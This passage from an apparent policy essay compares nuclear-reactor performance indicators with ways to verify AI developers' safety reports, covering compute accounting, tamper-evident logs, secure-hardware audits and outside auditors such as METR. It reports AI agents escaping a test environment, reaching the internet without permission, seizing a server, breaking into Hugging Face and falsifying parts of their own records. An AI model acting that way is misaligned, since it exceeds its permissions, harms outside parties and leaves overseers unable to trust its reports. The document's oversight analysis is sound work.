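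Another possibility is that the fourteen indicators are not sensitive enough. When the NRC proposed that 80% of key emergency staff should have taken part in a drill within two years, some of its inspectors thought the threshold was too generous to be meaningful. In an early trial of the indicator for releases of radioactive material, only 4 of 11 plants with a poor reputation in that area would have been white, and none of the six good plants would have been. So although a white result was informative, a green one was not very reassuring, even if every number was accurate.

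Gaming could also produce this pattern. Everyone in the control room can see scrams and power changes, and these events are hard to dispute, whereas licensees can influence several of the other figures through estimates, exclusions and scheduling. If licensees were gaming the indicators, one would still expect bad results for scrams and power changes. But one would expect the same if the plants had improved, since even a well-run reactor sometimes shuts down unexpectedly.

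The NRC could distinguish between these explanations with data it already has. Inspectors still issued some findings worse than green after 2015. If many of those findings concerned backup systems whose indicators were green at the time, the indicators were missing real problems. The NRC could then examine the licensees' estimates at those plants to see whether those estimates were why.

### Whether the indicators changed operators' behaviour

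Checking records can't detect gaming in which the licensee changes what happens at the plant and then reports it accurately. Some industry representatives raised this concern at the start, arguing that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate to trigger one when they see a problem developing. In the earlier example, a reactor with three scrams in 8,000 hours is green, and one more manual scram would turn it white.

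*Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) includes the alternative that NEI proposed. Licensees would count the occasions when conditions required a rapid shutdown (a scram), whether an operator or an automatic system carried it out. The NRC tested replacement indicators for six months and concluded that they would be less effective than the existing indicator and would not reduce the risk of unintended consequences. They would probably also have missed some scrams that the existing indicator counted, so the NRC kept it.

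This was probably the right decision. The original indicator counts automatic scrams as well as manual ones, so an operator who hesitates improves the figure only if the problem goes away by itself before the automatic system shuts the reactor down. The six-month pilot was also too short to reveal much about rare decisions under pressure. The dispute produced a plausible argument about incentives, but no documented case of an operator delaying a scram to protect the indicator.

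The indicator for unplanned power changes gives plants a more obvious opportunity to manage their figures. It counts a power reduction of more than 20% only if the reduction begins less than 72 hours after staff discover the problem. The NRC worried that a plant might wait three days after finding a fault before reducing power, so that the reduction would not count. It asked the industry to consider counting all large power changes. The industry replied that there was "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator in this way.

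That reply, which Spector also includes, was weak at the time because the new oversight process had been running for only about ten weeks and the industry's data came from 1996–1998, before the indicator had any consequences. The data did support a different objection, that a simple count would have penalised normal operation. Depending on the type of reactor, between a third and a half of all large power changes were for legitimate purposes such as required tests. The industry also admitted that managers might put off useful preventive maintenance to avoid adding to the count.

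The 72-hour rule is still in force, and an inspector could test for gaming as English health inspectors did with ambulance times. If plants were delaying power reductions until the deadline passed, the number of reductions would jump just after 72 hours. Some jump could be innocent, since the industry chose three days as a reasonable time to brief crews and find spare parts. A clearly urgent fault left for 73 hours would be much stronger evidence of gaming.

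In one case, the NRC knowingly let licensees improve a reported figure by running extra drills. The drill indicator measures how often staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities in time and recommend the right protective action. It turns white below 90%. A plant with 13 failures in 120 attempts over two years is at 89.2%. If it schedules extra drills and adds 20 successful attempts, it reaches 90.7% and is green again. Some NRC staff wanted to limit the number of attempts that could count. The agency decided against this because practice makes staff better at handling emergencies, which is the purpose of the indicator.

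The NRC saw a danger that a plant would send the same well-rehearsed team to every drill. It therefore added the second indicator, the share of key staff who take part. A drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate. A plant can still raise its score by practising, but not by relying on a few strong performers. The same idea would work for an AI developer that reports how well its safeguards perform. The developer could train against as many attacks as it liked, provided it reported what share of the known types of attack its tests had covered and included every one of those tests in the published rate.

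## Finding independent evidence for what an AI developer reports

The NRC could rely on light checks of scram counts because every scram also leaves independent evidence, meaning evidence outside the reporting company's control. Such evidence makes it risky to leave an event out of a count, which would otherwise carry almost no risk. There is far less independent evidence for AI developers' figures, although outsiders can sometimes repeat a developer's test.

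### The records of one scram

At 14:08 on 23 April 2026, Unit 1 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power because the pressure in the reactor was too high. The licensee notified the NRC at 17:34, within the four hours the rules allow, and also told the resident inspector. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* gives the time of the shutdown, the power level before and after it, and the names of the person who reported it and the officer who took the report. After a shutdown in February in which a plant also lost its outside power supply, notifications went to the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency too, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026*.

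The NRC also publishes a daily list of each reactor's power level and any scrams in the previous 24 hours. *Status of U.S. Nuclear Outages* (2023), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), explains that EIA republishes this list with its own generator data. EIA separately publishes each reactor's monthly output. These sources all depend on what licensees report. NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for April 24, 2026* carries the warning "unevaluated information provided by the facility", and EIA gets its output figures from survey forms. A licensee that lied consistently could put the same false figure in all of them.

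The licensee has little control over the electricity grid. When a large reactor stops, the grid operator has to replace its output immediately, and the plant's customers receive less power from it. Resident inspectors can also walk into the control room and look.

The four-hour deadline also protects against underreporting. When the licensee calls the NRC, it often can't know whether this scram will turn the yearly indicator white. By the time it has a reason to leave the scram out of its count, the event is already on a public website. But the traces don't establish whether a scram counts as unplanned.

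### What traces AI indicators leave

| Reported figure | Trace | Who holds it | Can the company alter or withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor scrams, for comparison | Lost output, event report, instrument logs, inspectors' observations | Grid operator, NRC, licensee | Only its own logs |
| Training compute | Chip purchases, electricity use, cloud bills | Chip sellers, utilities, cloud providers | Not the totals, but it can misstate what the chips were doing |
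| Dangerous-capability score | Saved model, test settings, transcripts | Developer | Yes, unless an outsider can rerun the test |
| Safeguard failure rate of a released model | Outsiders' own attacks on the model | Users and researchers | Not their records, but it can change the model afterwards |
| Incidents that affect outsiders | Logs and complaints of those affected | Victims, customers, incident databases | No, but the victims may not know whose model was responsible |
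| Internal incidents and near-misses | Logs, alerts, staff messages | Developer | Yes, and sometimes the model can too |
| Security measures | Settings and access records | Developer | Yes, until a break-in or a leak exposes a failure |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It doesn't measure safety, but it helps determine which rules apply to the model. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

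Regulators could start by checking developers' reports against records that already exist. Cloud providers log how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power the chips drew, because they need this for billing. These records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and nobody adds them up across providers. Electricity meters cover those data centres, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that tries to make this distinction has reached 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

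Compute accounting goes further by tracing how all the chip-hours were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which a data centre's operator records what its chips are doing. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. The developer shows that 30 million went to a declared training run and 10 million to serving customers, so 3.2 million remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden training run could have used at most about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, less than half of the EU's threshold.

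This limit holds only if the declared entries are true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking them with sensors outside the chips. If a developer hid a large run among its declared work, that work would seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips would draw more power than the work needed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that future chips could sign their own measurements. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

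Even perfect accounting would provide little evidence about safety, because a developer can train a model to imitate a larger one, or improve an existing model, with far less compute than the original training took. In the example above, 3.2 million chip-hours would be more than enough for many such changes.

### Incidents inside and outside the company

An incident count is much harder to check than training compute, as a July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows. The company had several warnings before its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had set up an improvised message board on an internal server in May, and around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed agents using it and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised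 that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

These events left traces in OpenAI's own systems and almost nowhere else. OpenAI did tell the maker of the server's software about the flaw the agents had exploited, so the software maker had a record of the flaw, though not necessarily of how OpenAI had found it.

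The break-in of 11–13 July was different because it left evidence on another company's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. So independent evidence of the break-in was public four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible.

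Hugging Face's records couldn't show what had happened inside OpenAI in May and June. OpenAI described those events itself after the break-in, while security researchers and executives were pressing it for a fuller account (Fortune, 2026). If the agents had never reached another company, outsiders would have had almost no way to discover that OpenAI had left the earlier events out of an incident count.

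Some outsiders collect AI incidents systematically. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reviewed the database's 300 most recent entries, which included incidents with self-driving cars and a machine-learning book with invented citations. Outsiders can see failures like these, but they would rarely see a near-miss in a developer's test environment.

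Outside reports can still help a regulator estimate how complete a developer's list is. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents affecting customers, and outsiders have independently documented 20, 10 of which are on the developer's list. The developer has recorded half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also recorded half of the rest, the true total is around 80. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. A regulator can't use this method for internal incidents, because there is no second list.

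### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log makes it hard for a developer to rewrite its incident records unnoticed. It uses hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file that change if even one character of the file changes. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to recalculate every later one. If the developer sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, the regulator can detect the alteration by checking the log against the hashes it already has. Sending the hash discloses nothing about the incidents.

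With a sealed log, the hypothetical developer that relabelled 28 of its 40 incidents as "anomalies" could still have changed the labels, but an inspector could have seen what staff called each event at the time. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records AI agents' work and adds a trusted timestamp to show when each record existed. A regulator could combine these timestamps with a deadline for logging new incidents, which would work much like the NRC's four-hour rule.

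The system that secures websites has long used public, tamper-evident logs, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only a three-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. Using such logs for AI is new. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained records of agents' actions, which its drafters have matched to the logging article of the EU's AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

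The hashes prove only that nobody changed an entry after sealing it. An entry that was false from the start would still pass the check, and in AI the model itself may have falsified it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, though always on a small scale.

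A log can also omit events, so an inspector could compare it with compute records to look for gaps. If agents used 10,000 chip-hours in a month and the logged sessions account for 9,000, a tenth of the activity is missing from the log. Somebody also has to read the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a way of recording an AI system's decisions, cautions that logging can support oversight but doesn't by itself satisfy a legal duty of oversight.

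### Tying a test result to a model

A good score means little to customers if it belongs to a different model from the one they use. A developer can publish a hash of the tested model's weight file, and anyone who has the deployed file can check whether it matches. But customers of a closed model never see that file. The weights are also only part of the product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in the surrounding settings, such as the instructions given to the model, the filters on its answers and the tools it can use. A matching hash is not evidence that these settings are the same unless the developer included them in the hash.

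Auditors could partly avoid this problem by asking the tested and deployed models the same questions many times and checking whether their answers follow the same statistical pattern. Brundage and colleagues expected this method to be feasible by mid-2026. A clear difference would be a good reason to ask the developer what it had changed, though the change might have nothing to do with safety.

Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter, and it can sign a statement about what ran inside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test models in such an environment. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The hardware runs the test and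 signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. It can later confirm to customers that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

The prototype worked, but only with a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The signed result therefore described a somewhat weaker model than the original, which would be a serious flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities. Schnabl and colleagues think that AI chips with suitable security features could reduce the extra cost to about fivefold.

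The largest models run on many chips at once, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that secure modes on AI chips did not yet support this. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure chips for a joint evaluation, but so far only on small systems that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into an earlier secure design by Intel.

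A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer can prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a model by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.

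Proving only the result is much faster than proving how the developer trained the model. An earlier method took about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image-recognition network, and a large model needs many steps. Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and an auditor could verify it in under half a second. These times are for a text of 512 tokens and cover the model's main operations, but not yet the complete process. If each question needed a separate proof, a test with 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours to prove.

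The method scores a model's predictions on fixed texts, so it is better suited to checking whether a model tends to refuse harmful requests than to measuring what an agent can achieve after hours of work with hacking tools. The proof also can't show that the developer committed its most dangerous model, or that customers get the model it committed.

Neither secure hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof guarantees that a test was well designed. If a developer allows its model only one attempt at each question, both methods can certify the resulting low score. They could help prevent selective reporting, though, if a regulator required developers to register every run in a public log before starting it. A developer that ran a test ten times could then no longer present its best result as the only one.

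### When outsiders can rerun the test

The best reply to all these worries is that AI developers' test results need fewer traces than reactor events do, because the tests can be repeated. A model is a file, so anyone with a copy can rerun the developer's test as often as they like, even years later. They can also change the questions or allow more attempts to learn things the original test didn't measure. In this respect, a capability score may be easier to check than a reactor indicator, since no inspector can restart the Hatch reactor under identical conditions to see whether it scrams again.

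Rerunning a developer's test works if the outsider has access to the same weights and uses the same settings, including the harness, the tools and the number of attempts. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of 1,000 attacks got past a safeguard, and an outsider who repeats the test gets 3%. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the outsider can run another 20,000 attacks and measure the true rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If it is 3%, we can't tell from the rerun whether the developer was lucky or selective, but for most purposes the true rate is more important.

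Outsiders can't rerun tests on a model they don't know about. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" to mean auditing a company's best-known product and missing a riskier system elsewhere. Compute accounting could help, because a large unexplained use of chips would be a reason to ask what else the company was running.

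A rerun can also mislead if the safeguards have changed. In the tests that led to the break-in, OpenAI ran its models without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Anyone who repeated the tests on the public version would have measured the models with those safeguards in place. Similarly, a rerun may produce a lower failure rate than an honest original figure if the developer has since added a filter, or a higher one if it has loosened a filter.

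Rerunning a dangerous-capability test is a much better way to refute a reassuring score than to confirm one. If a developer reports 47% and an outsider gets 62% with better tools, the developer's figure clearly understated what the model could do. If the outsider also gets 47%, it may be that neither team knew how to bring out the model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues accept that a short audit without deep access can't detect capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. Agreement between two testers is therefore only as reassuring as the more skilled tester's work, and less so if both used the same methods.

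Incident counts are the clearest exception to the argument from reruns because an incident, like a scram, is a past event. An investigator can put a copy of the model in a similar situation, and METR ran its own experiments as part of its investigation. But about 1,200 agents had used the message board and influenced one another. A new run might show that such behaviour can happen again, but it can't establish how often it happened in July.

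Regulators could make reruns more useful at little cost by requiring developers to keep the exact weights, settings and transcripts behind every published score for several years, and to send the regulator a hash of these files on the day of publication. The regulator wouldn't have to store the model or see it at first. If someone later doubted a score, an inspector could ask for the files, check them against the hash and repeat the test on the original model.

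## Giving outside auditors enough access

For weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nearly all the warning signs were in OpenAI's own systems. Outsiders can check evidence like this only if the developer or a law gives them access. Auditor access means what an outside assessor may see and do, from querying a finished model to reading internal logs and interviewing staff. In 2026 several developers gave unusually deep access to METR, the evaluation group that investigated the break-in. Its reports are the best evidence so far of what an auditor can learn with such access, and of how much that depends on the terms of access.

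### The terms of an audit

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, who reported most violations as passes. Anthropic also chose its auditor when it invited METR to examine the company in August 2026, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Donations fund METR, and its *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. METR therefore has little financial reason to please Anthropic, but it does have another reason, because Anthropic can decide not to invite it back.

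Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity, and it names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Readers would need to know what other business the two companies do together, because Chinese cities used side contracts of that kind to win over their monitoring firms.

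An auditor also has to examine the right model, which may not be available to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. An auditor with access only to the other two would have missed the highest score. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

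Each kind of access lets an auditor check different things.

| The auditor can see | And can therefore check | But may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model's outputs | Whether published results hold up and safeguards resist new attacks | Models and incidents that the company keeps to itself |
| Its weights and unedited reasoning | Whether stronger elicitation brings out more ability, and whether the model suspects a test | How the company uses the model |
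| Logs and internal reports | Whether incident counts and risk estimates match the records | Events that nobody recorded |
| Staff | Why a definition changed, and which records to ask for | Whatever staff are afraid to say |

Documents alone can be enough to expose a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. But an auditor who reads only what the company supplies is poorly placed to catch a dishonest company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR's staff warned afterwards that their practices would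 not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Even with this access, auditors are limited by time. METR's team at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours (2.5 × 11 × 40), more than half of what a year of baseline inspections took at a site with two reactors. It was a serious effort for one question about one company. But the NRC's inspectors return every year, and a developer can change its models within weeks of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that audit conclusions state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

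A short, announced visit also lets the company behave well only while the auditor is there. Anthropic's newer arrangement should reduce this problem. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

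The last of the terms is who decides what the public reads. In the spring exercise with four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but, according to METR, had no editorial control. In the autumn, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This matters a lot because readers who know where evidence is missing can discount the conclusion accordingly.

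### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside firm can audit a model by spending a week with the released product or months inside the company, and reports can describe both simply as outside audits. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
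|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Whether a particular system has the claimed properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer unchecked statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
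| AAL-4 | Evidence that would survive an attempt to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The hypothetical developer reported 12 incidents and relabelled another 28 as "anomalies". An AAL-1 auditor could test the released model and judge whether the account of the 12 incidents made sense, but would probably not learn of the other 28. An AAL-2 auditor who read the logs and interviewed the staff should find them. If the developer had prepared false logs for the visit, only an AAL-4 auditor could promise to discover it.

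AAL-2 is probably enough for a reactive gamer, which relies more on convenient definitions and weak tests than on forgery, but it would not be enough for a company that was deliberately hiding something. The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, not the developer's safety, so an excellent AAL-2 audit could still find serious safety problems. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI developers and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it gives little reason to doubt that the levels differ.

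METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, but it covered only one kind of risk.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. This speedup is a safety indicator because models that help build their successors could improve faster than the company can test and secure them. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and about fifteen interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR expected. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

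Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

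When METR included models from all developers, its result was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain too.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up a whole project as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

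*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that access to the newest unreleased models moved the benchmark estimate from about 1.7, a figure from one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9, a small change compared with the margin of error. But the internal models did make a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders could not have established this from released models alone.

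METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Trusting an auditor that the developer invited is an improvement on trusting the developer, but readers still can't check most of the key evidence themselves.

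### What the public version of a risk report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of a statement by Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's boost to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

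The public statement was not false if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but it was selective because it left out the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. The omission mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. An outsider needed both versions of the report to find the omission, and could not have found it by testing a released model.

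Anthropic disputed little of METR's analysis. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the statement.

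### Staff who talk to auditors

OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found several new vulnerabilities. That same month, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can speak to an auditor.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about the reasons.

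Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' open letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be an integral part of the job.

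Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not said what the three shared or which rule they were accused of breaking. A company does need to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an auditor's involvement doesn't make every disclosure acceptable. But the effect on an audit may be much the same whichever account is true. If staff can't tell which answers to an auditor might get them fired, the cautious ones will say little, and the auditor won't know what they held back. A developer could largely avoid this by giving both staff and the auditor a written list of what staff may tell the auditor without asking first. Whistleblower laws offer further protection.

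### Access by invitation and access by law

All of METR's access so far has depended on the developers' consent. Lawmakers have proposed or passed several ways to change that.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would set national rules for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill is not law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none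 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but thinks its oversight would begin too late. Germer argues that auditors need real independence and records made at the time of the events. This criticism is fair because an auditor who arrives months later can't recover information that nobody recorded. Tamper-evident logs would address part of the problem.

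Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

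Licences would be useful mainly because a government can withdraw them. They would also let it set minimum standards of skill and security. But the auditors in Gujarat misreported even though they were certified. A licensed auditor that the developer selects is probably less reliable than an unlicensed one that a regulator assigns. While auditors are scarce, strict licensing requirements could also leave only a handful of firms eligible.

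Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act let the AI Office demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

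Of the three arrangements, only this one currently lets a public authority both choose the examiner and insist on access. However, the two articles provide for information and model evaluations, but do not mention staff interviews or a permanent presence in the company's offices. The rules also apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so they may not cover a prototype that the company never means to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

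### Objections to deeper access

Giving another outsider access adds a way secrets could leak, and a developer can't recall stolen weights. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026).

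Security is a strong reason not to send model weights to an auditor's computers, but a much weaker reason not to let auditors work on the developer's computers. METR reached its main conclusion about Anthropic from records and interviews, without using the unreleased models. An audit of how well a developer elicits its models' capabilities would require testing the models, but the auditor could run those tests on the developer's machines.

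Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold evidence from the public than from auditors. Anthropic may well be right that publishing its redacted evidence would help rivals go faster, which could make the underlying problem worse. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A second independent evaluator could also read the unredacted evidence and state whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions, without disclosing anything new to competitors.

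The direct cost of an outside audit is small for the largest developers. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's working time. The staff hours spent answering questions probably cost more, and so would any delay to a release. These costs could be serious for a small developer, which is a good reason to scale the duties to a developer's size, as the FRONTIER Act would.

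Skilled auditors are scarcer than funding. The same group, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI's agents and tested the internal models of four companies within a year. If a law required regular audits of every frontier developer, auditors would have to do many times that much work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation to increase the supply of auditors, and a separate body to audit them. Because the supply will take time to grow, a regulator would do better to start with deep audits of a few developers than to require shallow audits of all of them.

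The hardest objection to answer is that auditors can be captured by the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI developers' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with ties like these. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

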